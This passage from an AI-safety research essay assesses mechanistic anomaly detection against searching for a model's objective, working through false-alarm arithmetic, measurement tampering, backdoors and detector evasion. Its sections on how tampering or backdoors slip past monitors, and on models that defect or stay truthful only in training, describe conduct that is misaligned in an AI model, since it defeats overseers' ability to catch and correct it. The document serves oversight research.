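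About 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the sums right. An automated test matched 91% of these neurons to some simple heuristic. When the researchers disabled all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. The other heuristics still contributed to the right answer. They also examined saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different points in its training. The heuristics built up gradually, and they were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic.

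Doing arithmetic is very different from acting as an agent. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the categories of heuristic themselves, and that their models process a number such as 226 as a single unit. A model that processed it as three digits might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

### Networks that plan

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on the other side. It studies the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine, without the separate program that normally searches through possible moves. The experiments used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not, because simple rules are less likely to be enough to solve these.

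The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. When this was the square where the player's move after the current one should land, the effect was typically large enough to cut the probability of the correct current move from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious role, even the most influential had less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds. A simple probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies a great deal with the position.

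Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game. Probes could read from the agent's activations which way it would later push a box from each square. The agent built these plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. By editing these activations in the last layer, the researchers made the agent walk a longer route of their choosing in 98.8% of trials, and push a box along a longer route in 80.6%.

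*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the planning in a network of the same design to its weights. Some weights extend a planned path square by square, and others cut off dead ends or suppress the weaker of two routes. The paper describes the network as a real mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

Even so, some of what this network pursues isn't stored as a goal. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 in training, which favored short routes, and the agent generally takes them. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values it assigns to paths don't reflect their length. It usually picks the shorter route because its plans grow only a few squares at a time, so the shorter route connects the box to the target first. Searching the network for a stored preference for short routes would not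 turn one up.

Leela mixes look-ahead with heuristics. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collects 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers favor the right move but its final output doesn't. The network looks ahead in these positions much as it does in puzzles it solves, but its later layers increasingly favor safe moves, and 87% of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Look-ahead and the preference for safe moves may work together well in the rest of its play, but it is not yet clear how the network combines them.

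### Evidence from language-model agents

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent closer to the kind people worry about. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid, reasoning in text before each move. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Picking up the key when there is no door looks more like following a heuristic than pursuing the goal square.

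The model's activations also contain signs of planning. A probe could locate the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids. Another predicted the agent's next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But when Arghal and colleagues replaced activations, the agent acted differently only if they changed every layer at once. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about a plan that a probe can decode from information that affects what the model does. Most of the evidence for plans in GPT-OSS-20B is of the first, weaker kind.

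Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a strict definition, under which a model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word both causes the model to write it and shapes the text before it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" should first write "an" rather than "a". In the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability increased with size, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also found a short planning horizon inside models that reason step by step in text. These models are small by current standards, so the increase with size may matter more than how far they plan now. A model can also write its plan down, which reduces its need to hold one internally.

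### What a search for the objective finds

If a model is a bundle of heuristics, a tool that looks for a goal slot should find nothing. This result would be correct but hard to use, because the tool would also find nothing if it missed a real goal.

If the model is a bundle of heuristics, a method that infers a goal from its behavior will produce only a summary of that behavior. "It protects the diamond" could describe everything the rule-following guard did in training. The summary is useful in familiar situations, but it fails where following the rules doesn't protect the diamond, and it doesn't indicate where that will happen. Similarly, someone who saw the grid-world agent only on grids with locked doors, where 98.7% of its moves were optimal, might conclude that it wants to reach the goal and fetches keys when it needs them. Its behavior with the useless key shows that this summary is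 wrong.

Arghal and colleagues write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. They cite a proof that behavior gives only limited information about an agent's goal when the agent's internal model of the world is inaccurate or the environment changes. Reading the network directly doesn't necessarily solve this. Leela has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of the puzzles where its final layers overrode the right move, this output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. Someone who used that estimate to predict Leela's move in those puzzles would usually be wrong.

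Auditors can still look for individual habits, as they did in *AuditBench*. But in a bundle of heuristics they would need to find every habit that matters, and they would have no central aim by which to judge whether their list was complete.

### A thousand harmless rules

MAD is still well defined for a bundle of heuristics, but false alarms can become a serious problem because ARC's worst-case rule can leave out any reasons that together account for at most $\varepsilon$ of the trusted behavior.

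Suppose 1,000 harmless heuristics keep the diamond on camera, each accounts for 0.001 of the trusted behavior, and the operator sets $\varepsilon = 0.002$. The rule can then leave out any two heuristics. If a single heuristic is responsible for a new output, the rule leaves it out, whichever one it is, and the score is zero. The detector therefore flags everything, including exact copies of trusted inputs. Because the rule chooses again for each input, the false-alarm rate is 100% even though the operator suspected at most 0.2% of the behavior.

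The result is much better if ten heuristics contribute equally to each output. Each one is active on 1% of trusted inputs and supplies a tenth of the output there, so its overall share is still 0.001. The rule can again leave out two, but the other eight still explain 80% of the behavior. In general, if every heuristic has the same share $p$ and $m$ of them contribute equally to an output, the score is

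$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{k}{m}\right), \qquad k = \lfloor \varepsilon / p \rfloor,$$

where $k$ is the number of heuristics the rule can leave out.

| Heuristics contributing to the output | Score with $p = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.002$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

If ordinary outputs score 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 lets them through and flags an output that depends entirely on tampering. It also flags some outputs that depend partly on tampering. Suppose tampering accounts for 0.0001 of the trusted behavior. If it supplies 60% of a new output and four heuristics supply 10% each, the rule can leave out the tampering and one heuristic, so the score is 0.3. But if tampering supplies only 10% and nine heuristics supply the rest, the score is 0.8, the same as for an ordinary output, even though that 10% could tip a close decision.

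The arithmetic models are more like the case with ten heuristics, since disabling one type usually left the answer correct. Their heuristics also overlap a lot. A neuron that responds to even numbers is relevant to about half of all sums, so its share of the trusted behavior could easily exceed $\varepsilon$, and the rule would have to keep it. Narrow heuristics are harder to handle. If the vault guard has one rule for each kind of break-in, and each rule acts alone, a detector will flag all the rare ones.

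ARC gives a more extreme example, in which $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and the behavior comes from a billion equally important factors, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. On an input where the diamond stays in view because of ARC's "type 79927168", the detector can't distinguish that type from tampering. The ratio of $\varepsilon$ to each factor's share matters more than the number of factors. Here the ratio is one, so the rule can leave out one factor, which is enough to cause the false alarm.

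ARC considers such failures mild and manageable, and suggests two remedies. One is to make $\varepsilon$ smaller. With 1,000 equal heuristics, any value below 0.001 makes the rule keep them all, which stops the false alarms. But the operator must then be confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.001 of the trusted behavior. With 10,000 heuristics, the limit would be 0.0001. Real heuristics also differ in how often they act, so some will probably be rarer than any practical $\varepsilon$. If these rare heuristics act alone and together account for 3% of the model's ordinary behavior, the detector will flag 3% of ordinary inputs.

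The other remedy is to have the AI produce a distribution of plans that relies on the usual reasons in roughly the usual proportions. An operator could then score a batch of plans together. In a batch of 1,000 that used each heuristic once, leaving out two would lower the score only to 0.998. If a tenth of the plans relied on tampering, the score would be 0.9 or less. This removes most of the false alarms, but one tampered plan among 1,000 would hardly change the score, so the remedy doesn't help if a single bad plan could be a catastrophe.

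ARC's optimism seems justified if many broad heuristics together produce the model's behavior, but excessive if the heuristics are narrow, unless people can collect an exceptionally clean trusted set.

### Harm without a new mechanism

A familiar heuristic can also do harm, and the detector may fail to flag it. On the trusted set, the guard's rule of adjusting a blurred camera until it shows a sharp diamond always points the camera back at the pedestal. Then a thief takes the diamond and knocks the camera out of focus in a room with a poster of the diamond on the far wall. The guard follows its rule and turns the camera until it shows the poster. This is measurement tampering, but the guard is handling a blurred picture the way it always does, so a detector that monitors it has no new mechanism to find.

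Resampling exposed the AI that planned to defect on day 50 because it could overwrite the result of that AI's check on whether the day had come. The guard never computes whether the diamond in the picture is real, so resampling has no such result to overwrite. The guard's rule was safe because nothing else in the room looked like a diamond, and the network doesn't represent that fact.

To forecast the footage accurately, the vault's predictor may have to work out that the light reaching the camera comes from a poster. The diamond would then appear in the forecast for a new reason, and a detector that monitored the predictor could flag it. Xu's idea of watching only part of a system is more promising here than with the paperclip model, because this predictor isn't scheming. But many agents have no separate predictor. A predictor that is itself a bundle of heuristics might also infer "the diamond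 will appear" directly from "the camera is refocusing", as it always has.

Real networks make mistakes through mechanisms they normally use. The chess network Leela prefers safe moves, which is sensible in most positions, but in rare ones this preference overrides a winning sacrifice. About 46% of the overridden puzzle solutions lead to checkmate. Both the look-ahead and the preference for safety are part of Leela's normal play, so a detector that used ordinary games as its trusted baseline might well find nothing unusual, though nobody appears to have tried one on these puzzles.

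The arithmetic models fail in a similar way. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether wrong answers occur because too few heuristics apply to a sum. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the right answer slightly less total support. In the same way, an agent could make a mistake much more harmful than a lost chess game or a wrong sum.

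Ordinary anomaly detection might do better with the poster, because a camera feed that shows the far wall is an unusual input. An operator who suspects that a model is a bundle of heuristics therefore has a good reason to monitor its inputs too, even though this will cause more false alarms.

### When familiar rules act together

Heuristics can also be harmless separately and dangerous together. Suppose the guard locks the inner gate when the door opens at night, and releases a fire-suppressing gas when it detects smoke. Each rule is active on 10% of the trusted inputs, but the two are never active together. If a watchman comes in one night to investigate some smoke, both rules activate and he is locked in with the gas.

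Whether this counts as an anomaly depends on the detector. A subgraph that contains both rules will reproduce both actions, so a subgraph detector passes them. The worst-case rule also passes them if the behavior being explained is which actions the guard takes, since each rule accounts for far more than $\varepsilon$ of that behavior. If the behavior is instead the predicted danger to people in the vault, the explanation may need a term for the gate and the gas acting together. That term contributed nothing on the trusted set, so the worst-case rule can leave it out, and the detector raises an alarm.

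A detector that measures distance between activations is more likely to flag the combination. Suppose one unit is 1 when the gate rule is active and 0 otherwise, and a second unit does the same for the gas rule. On the trusted set, each has mean 0.1 and variance 0.09, and their covariance is −0.01. The Mahalanobis distance is 0.5 when neither rule is active, 3 when one is, and 4.5 when both are. A threshold of 4 would flag the watchman's case, but it would also flag a harmless combination of two rules that were equally rare and had never occurred together.

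The influence method of Keenan and colleagues could rate the same case as more normal than the trusted examples. Suppose that changes to the weights affect the two rules independently and by similar amounts, and that the loss on the new input is the sum of the losses from the two rules. The new input's loss then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, with trusted examples of either rule. An ordinary gate example has a correlation of 1 with other gate examples and 0 with gas examples, so its average over equal numbers of each is 0.5, lower than the new input's 0.71. If the classes matched the rules, the version that keeps only the highest class average would reverse this order, scoring the new input 0.71 and the ordinary example 1.

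A detector can't treat every new combination of heuristics as an anomaly. With 1,000 heuristics and ten active on each input, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets of ten, so nearly every input will use a set that no trusted input used. There are only 499,500 possible pairs, and each input contains 45, so a million trusted inputs would cover each pair about 90 times on average if the heuristics combined at random. Covariance propagation already works with pairs of activations, so it might offer a practical way to look for new pairs. Checking pairs could still miss harm that occurs only when three familiar heuristics act together, and real heuristics won't combine evenly enough for the trusted set to cover every harmless pair.

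### How the approaches compare

The table is for the case where each method works roughly as its designers hope. The mixture is a model like Leela, in which a planner and heuristics both influence the output.

| Picture of the model | Looking for an objective | Mechanistic anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separable goal | Can reveal the aim before the model acts on it, but current audits often fail | Gives no warning before the model turns, and detects the turn only if it treats the decision to be honest as part of the normal reason |
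| Bundle of heuristics | Finds no stored goal, or produces a summary that may fail in new situations | Detects new harmful rules, but also flags rare harmless ones and misses harm from familiar ones; detectors disagree about new combinations |
| Mixture | May find what the planner is aiming for but miss the heuristics that override it | Can detect a new decision by the planner or a new heuristic, but may miss a familiar heuristic that overrides a good plan |

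## What a flag does not say

Suppose a detector works as its builders hope and flags one of the vault guard's plans. The owner now knows that the process behind this plan differs from the processes behind the trusted ones, but not whether the plan is bad, why the guard chose it, what the guard will do on other nights, or what to change so that it doesn't happen again. If the guard has an objective and someone has identified it correctly, the owner is much better placed to answer most of these questions.

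### From unusual to bad

One test case ARC proposed is a language model writing a story in which a character screams. The model may represent the character as scared or as excited. A detector whose trusted set contains only scared characters should flag the excited ones, even though nothing is wrong with them.

Filan (2023) pressed Xu on this gap. MAD is useful only if bad behavior and unusual mechanisms mostly go together, and Filan doubted that they do. An AI that keeps people healthy and happy might invent new drugs, or make people better at judging its work. If the AI helps two people who watch the camera feeds stay well and concentrate, their reports will agree more often than before, and for a new reason. Xu said this was complicated and he wasn't sure of the answer.

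If the owner knew that the guard's objective was "the cameras show a diamond", they would have good reason to suspect an unfamiliar plan, because this guard would give up the diamond whenever faking the footage was easier. But even knowing a model's objective isn't enough to tell whether a particular output is trustworthy. For example, nearly all of the paperclip model's forecasts are accurate, even though its objective is terrible.

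Some of what makes an action bad may lie outside the network. A critic of ARC's program argues that following an instruction literally can be helpful or negligent, depending on facts that neither the instruction nor the model contains. To decide whether an employee did what a manager intended, one has to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and who else the action affected. On this view, people would still have to decide which differences matter even if they had a complete explanation of the network. The argument is convincing for broad questions about intent but much weaker for narrow ones, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The critic accepts that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about properties people can specify, such as whether a system concealed information.

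The difference between a flag and an objective is clearest when the owner wants to predict something. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Someone who understood this could say in advance when the model's accuracy would deteriorate. A flag concerns one input, and on the next night the owner has to run the detector again. (If the guard is a bundle of heuristics, it has no single objective to name, and this advantage disappears.)

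A flag also gives developers little idea of what to repair, since it identifies an input rather than a cause. If they knew the model's objective, they could look for the rewards or data that produced it, or replace the target if the network has a goal slot. Even knowing the objective may not be enough. Christiano warns that developers who detect misalignment may have no great response. They can put more effort into training and monitoring, but those methods may already have reached their limits. They can also slow down, but he expects long delays to become increasingly difficult.

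### When the detector stays silent

If the detector raises no alarm, the owner learns only that the new output resembles the trusted ones in the way the detector measures. The detector treats any fault in the trusted set as normal. Keenan and colleagues concede that samples with trustworthy mechanisms may be hard to obtain in some settings.

Flattery is a realistic example. Johnston and colleagues point out that language models learn to flatter people during training, perhaps because flattery influences supervisors without their noticing. If a fifth of the trusted answers earned good ratings through flattery, flattery would be one of the normal reasons for a good rating. ARC's worst-case rule wouldn't help, because a fifth is far above any practical $\varepsilon$.

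In the interview, Xu asked how anyone could know that the trusted set is clean, and he had no firm answer. One idea was to start with a policy whose weights are random. Such a policy can't carry out a coherent plan, so it can't hack the sensors, and if the diamond appears safe, it is because the diamond is there. One could then check whether the diamond appears safe for the same reason under the trained policy. The random policy's examples would be free of tampering by the AI, but they would also include no competent defenses, because a random policy can't defend a vault either. A plain detector would therefore flag the trained policy's good plans as new.

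Even a clean trusted set goes out of date. Suppose the owner adds a sixth camera to a vault with five. Xu expects the AI to ignore the new camera when choosing plans, because the mechanisms that define a safe diamond involve only the old ones. People would need a new trusted set that covers all six, and they could use the first five cameras to check it. If they replaced every camera at once, they might have no reliable way to check the new examples.

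### How many flags are real

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, ten of them bad, and a detector flags nine of the ten. If it also flags 5% of the harmless outputs, it raises about 50,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 5,600 marks a bad output. Keenan and colleagues give 5% as an example of a false-alarm rate that an operator might aim for on the trusted set.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million outputs | Share of flags that are real |
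|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 1 in 2 |

For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about nine in a million. An operator would need well over 100,000 harmless test outputs to measure a rate that low. Existing detectors' AUROC scores, even those near 1, don't show that the detectors can reach that rate.

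Xu hoped for very low false-alarm rates when new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set. If a detector whitelisted every mechanism from a million trusted samples and flagged only the rest, he expected a rate on the order of one in a million.

Xu's estimate is about right for a single rare mechanism, but the outputs of many rare mechanisms add up. Suppose the model has 10,000 harmless mechanisms, each of which produces one output in a million. A million trusted samples will miss about 37% of them, and the missed ones will produce about 3,700 of the next million outputs. Ten million trusted samples would include practically all of them. A model with many narrow heuristics therefore needs a much larger trusted set than the estimate suggests, and people have to vouch for every sample in it.

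### Acting without a verdict

Some responses to a flag don't require anyone to decide whether the output is bad. The simplest is to block every flagged output. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this blocks about 50,000 harmless outputs per million, probably including many of the most original ones. Blocking is also safe only when doing nothing is safe. If a thief is already drilling through the wall, blocking the guard's unfamiliar defense may let the thief take the diamond.

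Blocking a flagged output does not change the model, so a model with a bad goal can try again. If the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each of ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through.

Discarding flagged training examples, as Johnston and colleagues suggest, does less harm than blocking outputs because little depends on any one example. But the discarded examples will disproportionately show new behavior, some of which developers wanted the model to learn. The detector also affects which bad behavior remains. Suppose the model tampers in 101 training episodes. In 100 of them it uses a method that the detector flags 99% of the time, and in the other it uses a method that the detector never flags. After discarding, about one episode of each kind remains. Most of the tampering is gone, but about half of the tampering that training still rewards now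 uses the method that the detector never flags.

A harsher policy is to treat every anomaly as harmful and train the model to avoid it. Jenner suggests this for activities that even a detailed audit can't resolve. It discourages good new behavior along with bad, and it puts much stronger pressure on the model to avoid detection. Jenner lists as an open question whether a model trained this way would stop tampering or learn to evade the detector. Christiano worries that penalties in general may leave a model still seeking reward but better at avoiding the penalty, and he thinks the evidence of the last few years has made this look more likely.

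### Acting on a verdict

Most of these problems would shrink if someone could separate the harmful flags from the harmless ones. Jenner imagines a company staffed entirely by AIs, whose owner has an auditor check for illegal or dubious activity. A detector checks for signs that a favorable audit came about in a new way, such as by the AIs tampering with documents. The owner then pays for a much deeper audit of the flagged activities than they could afford for every activity. This is probably the best use of a flag, since the owner needs it only to decide where to look.

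Reviewing 50,000 flags at ten minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work to find nine bad outputs. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they mistake 1% of the harmless outputs for bad ones, they will report about 500 harmless outputs along with at most nine bad ones.

Reviewers have less work if they judge mechanisms instead of individual outputs. In the process Xu described, people inspect a flagged mechanism and add it to the white list if it is harmless, so it no longer triggers alarms. An experiment by Keenan and colleagues suggests how to group flags. They planted two backdoors in one language model, and their correlations put the two kinds of triggered output in separate clusters, away from normal outputs. A reviewer could then inspect a few examples from each cluster. But a mistaken approval stops the detector from flagging that mechanism whenever it is used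 again, and reviewers could easily approve a mechanism that does nothing harmful the first few times. Xu had in mind a world that doesn't change too fast, where the AI never needs to act in ways people don't understand.

Xu called the question of what to do after an alarm "a bit confusing". The usual answer is to shut the system down and retrain it. A shutdown can be dangerous, and retraining requires someone to judge the flagged behavior correctly. ARC notes that people may be unable to supervise the flagged cases adequately even once they have them. If the owner judges a tampering plan by its footage, they will mark it as a success, and retraining will reinforce the tampering.

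Review and the white list fail for the same reason. According to *Returning to ARC*, even optimists about monitoring and control typically expect these methods to fail at some point, once people relying on untrusted advice can't recognize malicious behavior when it is pointed out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen. AI assistants could help reviewers, but Christiano fears that people may be unable to tell whether an assistant has found a real threat or is raising a false alarm.

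### A cheap detector, then an expensive one

Keenan and colleagues suggest using their slower influence method only to check a fast monitor's flags, which would save a lot of compute. At the speeds they measured on Gemma 2 2B, the influence method would take about 139 days to process a million inputs one at a time. If a fast monitor flagged 5% of them, the two stages together would take about eight days.

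A second stage would also reduce false alarms, though probably not by enough. Suppose each stage catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. Out of a million outputs, ten of them bad, both stages would flag about eight bad ones and 2,500 harmless ones, so about one flag in 310 would be real. For half the flags to be real, the second stage could wrongly confirm only about eight of the 50,000 harmless outputs it received.

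The two detectors' errors may well not be independent. Keenan and colleagues argue that the methods provide different signals, but leave measuring the difference to future work. An output that the fast monitor flagged by chance will probably pass the second check. But a good plan that uses a new mechanism is likely to look unusual to both detectors, so a second stage would do little to reduce the false alarms that matter most.

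The second stage also can't recover anything that the first one misses. In one test, the model had been trained to make its backdoor hard to detect from activations. The influence method scored an AUROC of 1.00, while the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.66 and the best activation-based detector 0.91. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.66 would have to send about three-quarters of the harmless inputs to the second stage to catch 90% of the bad ones. At 0.91, it would still have to send about a quarter. This would remove much of the saving in compute.

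Neither stage establishes that a mechanism is harmful. Keenan and colleagues describe how a defender who has already collected some bad examples can get slightly more information by also measuring how closely a new output's losses follow those of the examples. This could show that a flagged output resembles a known problem, but it wouldn't help with a kind of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.

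### Reading the flagged features

Keenan and colleagues expect a detector's flags to be examined further with interpretability methods. Jenner notes that many detectors can show what was odd about the activations, such as an unusually large component in one direction, and that a researcher who worked out what this direction represents might be able to tell whether the anomaly was bad. A low influence score is less helpful because it doesn't identify any part of the network to examine.

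Samuel Marks, one of the researchers behind the auditing game, has proposed judging models by what their internal features mean, which he calls cognition-based oversight. He assumes that people can't distinguish a good model from a bad one by their behavior, and asks which model reaches its outputs in the intended way.

He and his coauthors tested the idea by turning a small language model, Pythia-70M, into a classifier of people's professions. In its training data, gender and profession always went together, so the classifier could have learned either. On balanced data, where the two varied separately, its answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession 62% of the time. The researchers then tried to detect and fix this without using any balanced data. They found the 67 sparse-autoencoder features that contributed most to the classifier's answers, looked at what each one responded to,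 and judged that 55 were about gender. Disabling those 55 raised accuracy on profession to 89%. Retraining the final layer raised it to 93%, the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

MAD could not have done this if the same training data had been its trusted set. The classifier used gender on those examples, so using gender would have counted as normal. When the classifier later got someone's profession wrong because of their gender, a detector that tracked mechanisms would have been correct not to flag the error. The researchers learned what was wrong and what to change by reading the features.

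The researchers could easily decide that a feature about gender didn't belong in a classifier of professions. Marks expects the method, as it stands, to fail on eliciting latent knowledge, because researchers label features mainly by the inputs that activate them and the outputs they promote. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" could look the same on every example that people can check. He is more hopeful about measurement tampering, where a bad classifier's answer should always depend on features about the cameras. This works for a classifier meant to report on the diamond, but it wouldn't work as a test of the guard's plans, since an honest guard also needs those features to protect the cameras.

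The two approaches could help each other. Researchers can read 67 features by hand, but a large model may use far more. A detector could direct them to the features that matter on a flagged input but never mattered on the trusted set. Researchers would then have to do some of the interpretive work that MAD was designed to avoid, but only for flagged cases. This would help reviewers who can't judge a plan, but only if the features behind the plan are easier to understand than the plan.

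### Use in practice

It is unclear whether any AI developer uses MAD to oversee deployed models. Johnston and colleagues think MAD may be useful in low-stakes applications but needs further advances for high-stakes ones.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview has headings on evaluating training environments, monitoring training data and testing that monitoring with simulated attacks. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 has headings on automatic offline monitoring of the company's coding tool, monitoring of proposed code changes, and security. None of these headings mentions a detector of unusual mechanisms, although a heading wouldn't necessarily reveal one.
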